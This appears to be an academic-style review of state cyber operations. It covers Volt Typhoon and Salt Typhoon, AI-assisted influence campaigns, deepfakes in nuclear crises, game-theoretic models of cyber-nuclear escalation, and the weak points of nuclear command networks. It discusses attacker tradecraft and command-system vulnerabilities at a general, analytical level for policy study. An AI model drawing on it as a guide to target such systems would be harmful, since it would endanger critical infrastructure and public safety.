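Volt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state hacking group that Microsoft and US agencies exposed in May 2023. The fullest official account is *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an advisory that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with the NSA, the FBI and others in February 2024. The agencies had found the group in the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam, which hosts major American bases. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

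The intruders typically get in through a flaw in a router, firewall or other internet-facing device. They then steal an administrator's password and copy the file that holds the passwords of everyone on the network. After that they use almost no malware and work with tools already on the victim's computers, a technique called "living off the land". In some cases they seem to have avoided using stolen accounts outside office hours. They also return to the same victims, and at one they probably copied the password file from three servers over four years, which kept their access current. Some looked for a way from the office network to the machines that run physical equipment. In one confirmed case they reached a control system and could have moved to a second.

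The agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. They inferred this from the choice of targets, many of which hold few secrets, and from how little the intruders did once inside. Dragos, an American company that protects industrial systems, reached the same view about a closely related group. Dragos's chief executive, Robert Lee, said in an article republished by SoylentNews that in 2025 these hackers were inside the systems that control industrial processes at US utilities, and that what they took was useful only for disruption or destruction.

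In December 2023, the FBI disrupted one of Volt Typhoon's relay networks, which was made up of hacked routers. Black Lotus Labs, the research team at the American telecommunications company Lumen, revealed in October 2026 that the group had already been building a replacement. The new network, which the researchers call Silent Train, passes each session through as many as six hacked devices, usually ending with one in the United States so that the traffic looks local. Monitoring the network led to hundreds of warnings to victims over three years (Help Net Security, *Volt Typhoon targeted enterprise control planes via ever-changing "Silent Train" relay network*, 2026). The group could build a new chain in under two minutes, and the lead researcher, Michael Horka, warned against treating the findings as a complete count (The Vanguard USA, *Black Lotus Labs details Volt Typhoon's Silent Train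 network*, 2026). Sources also told DiMolfetta that Energy Department facilities and utilities had been affected (*China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, 2026).

The new findings make the group's purpose a little less clear. The victims include defence contractors, satellite communications providers and universities with military links, all ordinary targets for spying, and the hackers used Silent Train partly to extract data. Hawaii, California and Texas were the most frequent targets, which the researchers think is consistent with preparing access to communications and infrastructure that US forces in the Pacific would need in a crisis. *A breakthrough for the group on the trail of Chinese hackers* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that US officials see the targets as useful both for collecting intelligence and for causing physical damage. No public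 report places the group inside the US nuclear command system.

### Salt Typhoon: espionage through the phone network

US officials have said that Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, targeted nine telephone companies, including Verizon and AT&T, in its 2024 campaign and stole call audio and a large quantity of call records, according to Reuters, in *US was warned of telecom security risks years before Salt Typhoon*. The hackers also targeted the phones of Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, and his running mate, JD Vance. They copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could help China learn which of its spies the FBI was watching. In August 2025 the FBI said that the group had hit at least 200 American organisations and reached 80 countries.

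CISA (2025) and partner agencies described overlapping activity that month as feeding a global espionage system. This is much more familiar than Volt Typhoon's operation, since governments have long eavesdropped on each other's leaders. Most of the companies' customers would not have noticed anything.

The American response was slow and mostly defensive. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) found that a report commissioned by CISA had warned in June 2022 of "major structural vulnerabilities" in US phone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden argued that publishing it would have given Congress time to prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks, but it is hard to know whether he is right. One of the weaknesses the report identified was SS7, an old protocol for connecting phone networks. Two former officials told Gallagher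 that the hackers did not get in through SS7, although one said they had used it for early reconnaissance. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment or network connections in the United States. One of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers.

In January 2025 the United States did sanction a Chinese company that it linked to the group. It responded similarly to QTFY, which had broken into the Energy and Justice Departments, NASA and three of the Energy Department's national laboratories. The Justice Department seized three internet domains, and other agencies published the hackers' methods. NBC Palm Springs reported in *US Says Chinese Cyber Spies Targeted Hospitals, Agencies and Military* (2026) that Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States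 the following month. When Fox News asked whether Trump would raise the hacking with Xi, Attorney General Blanche declined to say.

### China's accusations against the United States

China denies all of this and accuses the United States of hacking. It has called the Volt Typhoon claims a politically motivated disinformation campaign, as the Slovenian newspaper Slovenske novice reported. In 2024 China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center published three reports arguing that American agencies had invented the Volt Typhoon story. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games. That October China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. The ministry said sabotage there could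 disrupt communications, finance and the power supply.

Outsiders have not been able to confirm these claims, but the general accusation is plausible. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and reported by The New York Times in 2014 showed that the NSA had broken into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei. In 2019 the newspaper reported that the United States had placed potentially damaging code in Russia's power grid. Healey and Jervis, who are not generally hostile to US policy, remark that the United States "was a predator long before it was prey". American security companies publish far more than anyone else about the hackers they catch, and they mostly catch their own country's rivals. A reader who counted only well-documented cases would therefore conclude that China and Russia do nearly all the hacking.

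### How the theories fare

Volt Typhoon fits several theories. It supports Gartzke's view that hacking complements force, since cutting off water or power near a port would help China mainly if its forces were moving at the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a private meeting the previous December. If that report is right, China may also be using the intrusions as a warning, although its public denials make the warning less clear. Cyber persistence theory would predict both the rebuilding of the network after an FBI takedown and QTFY's eight years of steady activity.

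Iran's behaviour fits that theory less well. Williams cites a 700 per cent rise in cyberattacks on Israel after the strikes on Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025. The figure depends heavily on the definition of an attack, but an increase that large suggests that political events drive at least some hacking. Perhaps conspicuous attacks increase after such events while long-term intrusions continue regardless.

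Salt Typhoon is close to a textbook case of Rovner's intelligence contest, including the sanctions and better security that followed. Volt Typhoon fits his account less well. Spies do prepare sabotage for future wars, but holding a rival's water supply at risk is closer to military planning than to stealing secrets. Trade has not kept China out of American networks, but China has not switched anything off either, and Nye's argument explains the second fact better than the first.

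Under the stability-instability paradox, a nuclear-armed China has good reason to prefer covert access to open attack. But China would have much the same reason without nuclear weapons, because it would still face a stronger American military in the Pacific. Iran is a fairly good example, since it has no nuclear weapons and its Revolutionary Guards have targeted American water systems for years.

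### Measuring the effects of influence operations

Researchers can usually see the posts in an influence operation, but it is much harder to find out whether they changed anybody's mind. In a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined Russian posts on Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election. They studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had answered surveys during the campaign and let the researchers link their answers to their Twitter accounts. One per cent of these users accounted for about 70 per cent of the exposure to posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency, a company that ran fake American accounts. Strong Republicans saw the most. In the last month of the campaign, the average user could see about 4 posts a day from the Russian accounts, against 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful link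 between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting.

The study covers one platform, and it leaves out the emails that Russian hackers stole from the Democrats and passed to the press, which got much more attention. Fewer than 80,000 votes in three states decided the election, and a sample of 1,500 could not detect a shift that small. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that the fake accounts swayed many people.

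AI changes the cost of such campaigns and perhaps their power. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), had nearly 77,000 people in Britain talk to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better prompting up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to the individual had much less effect. The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and were wrong more often. In a similar experiment before the 2024 US election, published in *Nature* in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues found that a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the effect earlier studies had found for political advertisements. In Canada and Poland, the shift among opposing voters was about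 10 points.

People in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot for several minutes. Foreign governments first have to win that attention, and most fail. OpenAI reported in June 2025 that it had banned accounts behind several covert influence operations, some of them probably Chinese, and that most had attracted few genuine readers. Morgan Wack and colleagues studied a more successful operation in *Generative Propaganda* (2025). In September 2023, a site with ties to Russian propaganda that posed as an American news outlet began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles. It then published much more, on a wider range of subjects, and participants in a survey experiment found the AI-assisted articles about as credible and persuasive as the earlier ones.

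More influence campaigns are using AI. Microsoft counted over 200 cases of foreign adversaries using AI to make fake content in July 2025, more than double the number in July 2024. In August 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University described documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which had compiled profiles of 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other prominent Americans. The documents do not show that GoLaxy used the profiles to target Americans.

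The reaction to a campaign can also have large consequences. In December 2024 Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the surprise winner and suggested that a foreign state was involved. Nobody has measured how many votes the campaign changed. During the 2026 Iran war, allegedly Israeli hackers took over BadeSaba, a religious calendar app with millions of users, and sent its users anti-government messages. The operation combined hacking with propaganda, but Williams reports no evidence of what the recipients did.

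### Fabricated media in a nuclear crisis

Erin Dumbacher, an American nuclear policy specialist, argues in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Dnes.bg published in Bulgarian, that a deepfake (convincing fake video, audio or images made with AI) could be dangerous even if it misled only a few officials for a few minutes. If US sensors reported an attack, officials would look for confirmation in other sources, including foreign leaders' statements and social media. A fake video of a Russian or Chinese leader announcing war could then seem to confirm a false alarm. The president can order a launch without consulting anyone, though US policy also allows the president to wait until a weapon has landed.

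Cimbala and Lowther write in *Nuclear Crisis Management for the Information Age* that leaders trying to get out of a crisis need trustworthy information, clear signals, enough time, an accurate idea of the other side's intentions, and a way for it to retreat without humiliation. Disinformation can interfere with all of these, so they think hacking is more dangerous when used to deceive than to destroy.

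The best-known wartime fakes failed. In March 2022 a fake video showed the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his troops to surrender. It was clumsy, and Zelensky quickly answered with a real video. In June 2023 hacked Russian stations broadcast a fake speech by Vladimir Putin announcing general mobilisation, and the Kremlin denied it the same day. An earlier fake, made without AI, concerned nuclear weapons more directly. In December 2016 a fake news story claimed that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel said the story was false, and the matter ended there.

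False reports spread during the conflict between India and Pakistan in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir in April, India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May and the two sides fought for four days. Indian television channels reported an attack on the port of Karachi that had not happened. A deepfake showed Pakistan's military spokesman admitting the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian outlets treated it as real. Video game clips circulated as combat footage. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate, a research group in Washington, collected 437 misleading posts on X, of which only 73 carried a correction from other users.

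Some of the falsehoods concerned cyber and nuclear matters. Posts claimed that Pakistani hackers had knocked out 70 per cent of India's power grid, which the Indian government denied. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted cyberattacks, of which 150 succeeded. Rumours spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear weapons site at Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal publicly denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that there had been no radiation leak in Pakistan.

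There is no public evidence that India or Pakistan acted on a fake. The governments' statements may have caused more confusion than the fakes did. India did not admit until the end of May that it had lost aircraft, which made invented losses harder to disprove. On 10 May Pakistan's military said the prime minister had called a meeting of the National Command Authority, which controls the country's nuclear weapons, and the defence minister then said no meeting had taken place. The fighting stopped that afternoon, after American mediation and a telephone call between the two armies' directors of military operations. A deepfake on social media could not have interfered with that call, although someone who had hacked the line or cloned a general's voice might have.

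## Theories of hidden cyber weapons in a nuclear crisis

Scholars can learn little from past hacking about a crisis in which one nuclear power has secretly broken into the other's command system, so they have had to rely on theory. They disagree mainly about whether a frightened victim or a confident hacker would be more dangerous.

### Why a secret advantage could lead to war

Gartzke and Lindsay are sceptical about most warnings of cyberwar, but in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* they make an exception for hacking a nuclear command system. They start from the premise that states often fight because they disagree about who would win. If both sides knew the outcome, they could usually find a deal that left each better off than a war would. Nuclear weapons reduce this disagreement because states can reveal them without making them much less effective. The otherwise secretive Soviet Union paraded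 its missiles through Red Square in front of foreign military attachés and let American satellites watch its bases.

An exploit, by contrast, has to stay hidden. If one state secretly disables part of its rival's command system, the real balance changes but the rival's view of it stays the same. Given what they know, both states then reasonably see no need to back down, because the hacker knows it has gained an advantage and the rival still believes it can retaliate.

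The danger is greatest in brinkmanship. Neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war over a disputed island, so each tries to frighten the other by raising the risk of an uncontrolled war, for example by putting forces on alert, until one decides the risk is too high. A state that secretly believes it will escape retaliation will tolerate more risk than its opponent expects. A country under another's nuclear protection may also take risks that it would avoid if it knew a hacker had disabled its protector's command system.

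The United States seems to have planned something similar during the Cold War. An East German intelligence officer obtained documents, allegedly from a source inside NATO, on an American programme called CANOPY WING. The plans included blocking Soviet communications just before an attack and using computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines. Gartzke and Lindsay think such a plan makes sense only alongside a strike on the opponent's weapons, because the opponent will eventually repair its networks and then expect an attack.

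### A worked example

Suppose states A and B are in a dispute that A values at 10, and nuclear retaliation by B would be a loss of 100 for A (the numbers are invented). If A backs down, its result is 0. If A presses on, it wins the dispute unless the crisis ends in nuclear war, which has probability q. A's expected result from pressing on is then 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which is positive only when q is below 10/110, or about 9 per cent. B can do the same calculation, so it expects A to give in once the risk reaches about 9 per cent.

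Suppose that A has secretly broken into B's command system and believes that its exploit would block retaliation 95 per cent of the time. A's expected loss from a war falls from 100 to 5, and its limit rises to 10/15, or about 67 per cent. B does not know about the break-in and still expects A to give in at 9 per cent.

How far the risk climbs depends on B. Suppose the territory is closer to B, which values it at 30 and would also lose 100 in a war. B's limit is then 30/130, or about 23 per cent. Without the exploit, A would give in at 9 per cent. With it, B keeps raising the risk past 9 per cent because it believes A is about to back down, and the crisis continues until B gives in at 23 per cent. If B had known about the exploit and been unable to fix it, B would have expected to lose and would have had little reason to start raising the risk. A secret exploit therefore makes the crisis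 more dangerous than it would be with no exploit, or with one that B knew about and could not fix. B might guess that A had an exploit when A refused to back down, but it could also conclude that A cared more about the territory than it had thought.

A may be wrong about the exploit. When the risk of war is 20 per cent, A expects pressing on to be worth 7 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5). If B unknowingly closed the flaw with a routine software update, the true average is −12. Even if the exploit has a 50 per cent chance of working, the average is −2.5, and A would be better off backing down.

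If B discovers the exploit and fixes it, A's limit drops back to 9 per cent and A should give in. But B now knows that A was preparing to disarm it, which makes the next dispute harder to settle. If the fix takes B a week, A can use its access as a threat in the meantime. On these numbers B should give in, though a frightened government might not.

*A Cyber-Nuclear Deterrence Game* (Soper, 2019) reached compatible results with a formal model based on Chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. When only one side had advanced cyber capabilities and both knew it, the outcome was more stable because the stronger side could stand firm. When each side was unsure of the other's capabilities, a one-sided advantage could increase or reduce stability, depending on their prior beliefs. Conflict was more likely when both sides had advanced capabilities,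 whether or not they knew about each other's. In the example above, if B also had a secret exploit that it thought 95 per cent reliable, its limit would be 30/35, or about 86 per cent. The risk could then reach 67 per cent before A gave in.

### The cyber commitment problem

A could avoid much of this danger by telling B about the exploit, but B would then repair the flaw and could not credibly promise otherwise. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor, when Japan could not threaten the attack it had planned because the United States would have dispersed its fleet. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and defenders patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A vaguer threat does not help, because a state with no exploit could make the same one.

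There are exceptions. A reputation for skilled hacking may make rivals more careful in general, and a device hidden in hardware might take too long to remove during a crisis. A state that had planted one could reveal it and demand concessions, but the victim could break the deal after repairing its systems.

Schneider and colleagues also use the phrase for the related danger that an advantage which will expire tempts its owner to use it early. Lindsay lists this separately as the "cyber effectiveness window". In *Timing of cyber conflict*, Axelrod and Iliev (2014) worked out how high the stakes must be before it makes sense for an attacker to use an exploit rather than save it. This depends on the exploit's persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if nobody uses it, and its stealth, the chance that it will still work next year after use.

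In their simplest example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, from 1 to 6, and using the exploit halves its chance of surviving. If persistence is 10 per cent, the attacker should use the exploit at once, even for a stake of 1. If persistence is 100 per cent, the attacker should wait for a stake of 4 or higher. Low stealth also favours waiting, as do stakes that are usually small but occasionally enormous.

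In quiet years, an attacker with access to a nuclear command system has reason to wait, because the access would be most valuable in a very rare event and could probably be used only once. In a severe crisis, the stakes are already high, and the access is less likely to last because defenders search their networks harder and switch to reserve equipment. The pressure for early use should therefore be strongest when it is most dangerous. However, the model leaves out retaliation, and fear of retaliation is the main reason not to attack a nuclear arsenal.

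### Pre-emption from fear

A hidden exploit is dangerous because the victim does not know about it. A more familiar worry is that the victim does notice an intrusion and launches its weapons before it loses the ability to do so. Gartzke and Lindsay cover both cases by asking whether a hacker got in, whether the target noticed anything (a false alarm counts), and whether the target could fix the problem in time.

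| What the target notices | No hacker got in | A hacker got in |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Deterrence holds | The two sides misjudge each other, and war becomes more likely |
| A problem it cannot fix | The rival can bluff, or the target may strike out of fear | The hacker can coerce the target, or the target may strike out of fear |
| A problem it fixes | Mistrust grows | Mistrust grows |

They think the risk is highest between a strong state and a weak one, such as the United States and North Korea, because the strong state can hack well and the weak one relies on a small arsenal. They judge the added risk of nuclear war to be slight, but worth attention because such a war would be so terrible.

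A numerical example shows how a cyber intrusion could lead a state to strike first out of fear. Suppose that the state would lose 80 (S) by striking first and 100 (W) by being struck first. Striking first looks better only when p, the estimated chance of an imminent attack, is greater than S/W, which here is 80 per cent. A government would rarely have enough evidence to be that sure. Now suppose that it finds an intruder in its command system and fears that it could also lose its arsenal by waiting. It would then have nothing left to deter further attacks, so W rises to 200 and the threshold falls to 80/200, or 40 per cent, even if the opponent's intentions have not changed.

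Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, argues that fear of losing its weapons to hackers could push a state to use them early, regardless of how well the hacking would work. *Cyber-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the same fear will contribute to arms build-ups in peacetime.

A crisis could also raise the estimate of p. Cimbala (2022), in *Nuclear-Crisis Management and Cyber War*, notes that warning staff get used to an opponent's normal routine and may misread the unusual movements of a crisis, which makes them more likely to miss a real attack or report a false one. Cimbala also worries that smaller arsenals leave less room for error. Cold War arsenals were large enough that a few failures hardly mattered, but a state with a small force may fear losing all of it.

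The argument overlooks the option of giving in. In the earlier example, B would lose 30 by surrendering the territory and 80 by striking first. A frightened state should therefore strike only if it believes concessions would not stop the attack. Lindsay likewise says that launching to avoid losing the weapons is not strictly rational, because bad news about the military balance should make a deal more attractive. Of the 21 routes from hacking to nuclear escalation that Lindsay lists, only the cyber commitment problem works even if every leader calculates correctly. Two more might, with extra assumptions, and the rest require some misjudgement, panic or malfunction.

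That is limited comfort, because leaders sometimes decide that war is unavoidable. Cimbala's example is July 1914, when the governments in Berlin, Vienna and St Petersburg came to believe that only prompt mobilisation could save them from defeat. Robert Jervis warned in 1989 that the superpowers' beliefs about whether war was inevitable could help make it inevitable. Finding a hacker in a command system might persuade a government that the other side has already decided to attack.

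### The cybersecurity dilemma

A state that finds an intruder in its network can't easily tell whether the intruder plans to attack. Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies to hacking what international relations scholars call the "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. A state that wants to be able to sabotage a network in wartime has to break in long before. States also break into each other's networks for defensive reasons. The NSA, for example, entered computers that Chinese hackers were using and learned who their past victims and next targets were. Every intrusion into an important network is threatening, because a hacker who entered only to look can often use the same access to wipe the files.

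Lindsay points out that a state might look inside a rival's nuclear command system only to confirm that the rival can retaliate, which would normally reassure both states. But the rival would see much the same traces as it would before an attack.

*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (Buchanan and Cunningham, 2020) examines how a hidden cyber intrusion could escalate a crisis between the United States and China. The intruder would probably have broken in months or years earlier, but the victim would be more likely to discover the intrusion during the crisis, because defenders search hardest then. A recent break-in, careless work or a burst of traffic to the hidden code might suggest an imminent attack, but each has innocent explanations. An intruder's purpose can also change. Some evidence suggests that the hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine in 2015 had started out as spies.

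Buchanan and Cunningham set out four ways the victim might react. It might use force because the intrusion alone frightened it, or because it already wanted to and the intrusion tipped the decision. It might ignore the intrusion as too weak to matter, or take it seriously but hold back for other reasons. They found that official US policy recognises the danger of mistaking spying for preparation to attack. Chinese writings acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart but do not discuss the risk of escalation, and the United States and China had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. They conclude that nobody can dismiss the risk, but concede that their evidence could support a more reassuring conclusion, since the two countries had not had a military crisis since both developed these capabilities in the mid-2000s.

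The American response to Volt Typhoon is mildly reassuring, because it stayed limited even though US agencies had concluded that the group was preparing sabotage. But the targets were civilian infrastructure and there was no crisis at the time.

Other scholars questioned the dilemma in *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of reviews of Buchanan's book. Lindsay argued that leaders may avoid cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seem provocative, and later because ordinary weapons seem more effective. He also thought that leaders who know about the dilemma are less likely to fall into it. Rebecca Slayton, who studies the history of computing and defence, disputed the common view that attackers always have the advantage in cyberspace, a view that helps make intrusions frightening. She thinks the advantage depends on who is attacking whom. If defenders of nuclear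 command systems are unusually good, a single intruder should alarm them less. Nina Kollars suggested that victims may hold back because they cannot be sure that a government was responsible. This is less persuasive for nuclear command systems, which very few hackers outside a major state could enter.

### Doubt as a reason for caution

Some scholars expect uncertainty to make leaders careful. A government that doubts whether its launch orders will get through has a reason to avoid a nuclear war, including one that it starts itself. In the pre-emption example, the intruder doubled the loss from waiting, from 100 to 200. But the intruder might also stop some of the state's own missiles from launching. If that doubles the loss from striking first, from 80 to 160, the threshold returns to 160/200, or 80 per cent. Whether fear makes a first strike more likely therefore depends on which loss grows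 by a larger proportion.

The hacker may also doubt that its exploit will work. A's limit is 67 per cent if it thinks the exploit is 95 per cent reliable, but falls to 33 per cent at 80 per cent reliability and 17 per cent at 50 per cent. Modest doubt therefore removes most of the effect. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that states may behave more carefully if they suspect a weakness in their deterrent, but they expect most states to underestimate their own weaknesses.

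Caution may not last. In what Lindsay calls "prior capitulation", a state gives in after discovering that a rival has hacked its command system. The state then repairs its defences and enters the next crisis more suspicious and more determined. Doubt can also lead a government to delegate launch authority in advance or, as Schneider and colleagues warn, to automate part of the launch process, and either step makes an accidental launch more likely.

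### Overconfidence

Other theorists think a leader's certainty is the greater danger. Jennifer Mitzen and Randall Schweller argue that people under threat crave certainty and may settle on a confident judgement that the evidence does not support. Dan Altman finds reasons in human thinking and military organisations why planners expect too much from their campaigns. Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, warned in 1987 that a vulnerable command system could encourage a deliberate attack for purely military reasons. Schneider and colleagues combine these ideas in their third hypothesis, that misplaced faith in cyber capabilities leads to more aggressive attacks on an opponent's nuclear forces. In their wargames, teams with an exploit did act more aggressively than teams with only a weakness.

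An exploit against a nuclear command system would be easy to overrate. Its owners cannot test it on the real system without risking discovery, the system may change without their knowledge, and the agency that spent years obtaining access has an interest in believing that the exploit works. Lindsay distinguishes "counterforce overconfidence", in which the hacker is mistaken, from the cyber commitment problem, in which the victim is mistaken. Both can occur together if the victim doesn't know about the exploit and the hacker doesn't know that it has stopped working. Each side would then be willing to run risks that it would refuse if better informed, and the exploit would not weaken the victim's retaliation.

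### What would decide between the theories

The theories predict different behaviour in the same crisis, so they should be testable by changing what each side knows. If fear is the main danger, governments that find an intruder in their command system should raise their alert level and consider striking first more often than governments that find nothing. If doubt makes governments cautious, they should do so less often. If overconfidence matters most, risk-taking should depend on whether a government has an exploit, and one told that its exploit is 95 per cent reliable should take far more risks than one told 50 per cent.

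Testing Gartzke and Lindsay's argument also requires comparing a secret advantage with the same advantage when both sides know about it. An experiment would need two opposing teams, because the danger comes from the difference between their beliefs. It would also have to let them negotiate, since the case for pre-emption is much weaker when giving in is a real option.

Some of the answer depends on facts that governments keep secret. One is whether leaders know about an exploit, since it can't embolden them if they don't. Gartzke and Lindsay recommend that the president and defence secretary personally understand and authorise any operation against a nuclear command system. This would let a cautious leader refuse, but on Gartzke and Lindsay's own theory, a less cautious leader who learned of the advantage would be tempted to stand firm. Another secret fact is how often military hackers' exploits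 have worked when used, compared with how often their agencies said they would. If the agencies' estimates have been accurate, overconfidence is less of a worry, though a hidden advantage would still be dangerous.

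## Engineering assessments of nuclear command systems and missiles

The value of a secret exploit depends on what a hacker could do to a nuclear arsenal. Scholars and auditors have published a good deal about how an arsenal's systems fit together. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider treats an arsenal as a network and asks which parts it could lose and still work.

### The shape of the network

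A network consists of nodes, such as radars, command posts and bombers, and the links between them. Schneider borrows from percolation theory, which predicts how a network breaks down as it loses nodes. The internet has a vast number of small nodes and many routes between them, so it can keep working after losing a large share of its nodes at random. A network with a few big hubs and few routes may collapse after losing one or two hubs.

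Spare hubs protect a warning network much more when they differ from each other. As an invented example, suppose a hacker has a 30 per cent chance of disabling any one hub. If all warning data passes through one hub, the hacker has a 30 per cent chance of blinding the network. If any of five hubs can carry the data, the hacker must disable all five, and the chance falls to 0.3⁵, or about 0.2 per cent. But if all five run the same software, one flaw might disable them together, and the chance rises back towards 30 per cent.

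Governments still have good reasons to build central hubs, which are cheaper and easier to control. In Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, a podcast interview, Schneider compared the choice between central and distributed systems to storing photographs of her dog online. Copies in several data centres make her unlikely to lose them, but also give hackers more ways in. That access is a serious concern for a nuclear state, because only the legitimate leader should be able to order a launch.

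Schneider also considers whether the nuclear network shares its parts with conventional forces. Combining this with the number of nodes gives four kinds of network:

| | Few large nodes, few routes | Many small nodes, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Entangled with conventional forces** | Highest chance of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest chance of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Highest chance of deliberate nuclear use | Most resilient to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

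An attacker who can disable a few command hubs, and knows that they serve only nuclear forces, can predict the result and may be confident enough to gamble on a first strike. If the hubs also serve conventional forces, an enemy has a reason to attack them in a conventional war, and the victim may think a nuclear attack has begun. Many small shared nodes make poor targets, but the network they form is so complicated that operators may not foresee how a fault will spread, which makes accidents more likely.

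These are hypotheses, and the table does not include estimates of how likely nuclear use is in any of the four cases. Real arsenals also mix designs. The United States has many shared sensors that feed a few shared data centres, and its main command centre, in the Pentagon, also runs conventional operations. Much of the American system therefore belongs in the top row.

### Sensors and data centres

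For most of the nuclear age, the United States relied on a few satellites to detect missile launches. It now has many more sensors in space, on land and at sea. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) explains that American rules require two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, such as satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that track its flight. A hacker would have to deceive both to fake or hide an attack.

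Schneider concludes that losing one sensor would usually matter little, and that disabling many would require separate access and a separate exploit for each type. These conclusions do not hold where only one sensor covers a place, or where many sensors from one manufacturer share a flaw. American coverage is also uneven. Hays notes that the United States closed two southern radar sites, in Texas and Georgia, and that in 2021 China tested a system that could send weapons around the Earth to approach from the south.

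The sensors send their data to a small number of processing centres, and losing a centre would matter far more than losing a sensor. An attacker who disabled the centres might hope to destroy much of the victim's arsenal before the victim could respond. Schneider thinks the most capable states could interfere with a centre's electricity or cooling, but generators and manual backups would soon restore them, so the outage would help only an attacker ready to strike at once. Breaking into the encrypted links that feed a centre would be much harder.

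### Command posts and communication links

Schneider considers command posts the hardest targets to reach, and thinks losing them would be the most dangerous. There are few of them, and orders flow from them in one direction, which is a drawback of strict central control.

The United States has backup command posts. Hays lists a bunker at Raven Rock in Pennsylvania, the Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, and two types of aircraft. The E-4B can carry the president, and the E-6B can send launch commands to land-based missiles if the ground posts stop working. A hacker would have to disable all of these at about the same time. But many of the ground sites are near Washington or Colorado Springs, and the aircraft need runways, refuelling and frequent software updates.

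A launch order can travel by several routes, including ground radio, satellite and very low frequency radio, which reaches submerged submarines, so the loss of one route should not stop the order. Schneider considers satellite links easier to attack than other radio links, and cables on a country's own territory the most secure. Undersea cables are more exposed, and a leader must reach one end of a cable to use it.

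In *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*, a 2017 New York Times essay republished by Gulf News, the Princeton nuclear security scholar Bruce Blair described a serious weakness in a Navy radio link. In the mid-1990s, he wrote, the Pentagon found that outside hackers might have been able to take over a transmitter in Maine that sends launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected order without confirmation from a second source. Blair learned this from interviews with military officials, so outsiders can't easily check it. If his account is right, the Navy made a false order much less dangerous without having to make the transmitter perfectly secure.

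### Delivery platforms and weapons

Delivery platforms are the aircraft, submarines and launchers that carry nuclear weapons. Arms control and tighter budgets left the United States and Russia with fewer of them after the Cold War, so each loss matters more. Many of these platforms also have conventional missions. However, a hacker would need a different exploit for each type. A flaw shared by every missile silo, or by the navigation systems of a whole class of ships, would be far more useful to the hacker than a flaw in a single aircraft.

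Hackers cannot reach some information about platforms because it is not on a network. Acton points out that only the crew of an American missile submarine on patrol knows where it is. A state that tracks its mobile missiles by computer risks having their locations stolen, though it could stop tracking them or plant false locations for an intruder to find.

Schneider regards a cyberattack on the weapons themselves as the scenario most likely to lead to deliberate nuclear use. Several kinds of missile might contain the same computer chip or depend on the same satellite navigation system. An attacker that had secretly tampered with a shared component might believe that the victim's missiles would fail, and risk a first strike. The attacker would have to infiltrate the supply chain years in advance, which few states could manage. Blair found this difficulty less reassuring, because the United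 States buys much of its hardware and software from commercial suppliers and lacks adequate control over the supply chain for nuclear components.

### Why false data may be worse than broken equipment

Silencing the command posts or sabotaging the weapons would do more damage than corrupting data, but Schneider thinks both are very unlikely to succeed. False data is easier to introduce, and she expects access to improve as militaries learn to insert malicious code by radio. She ranks attacks on data as the most dangerous, considering both likelihood and damage.

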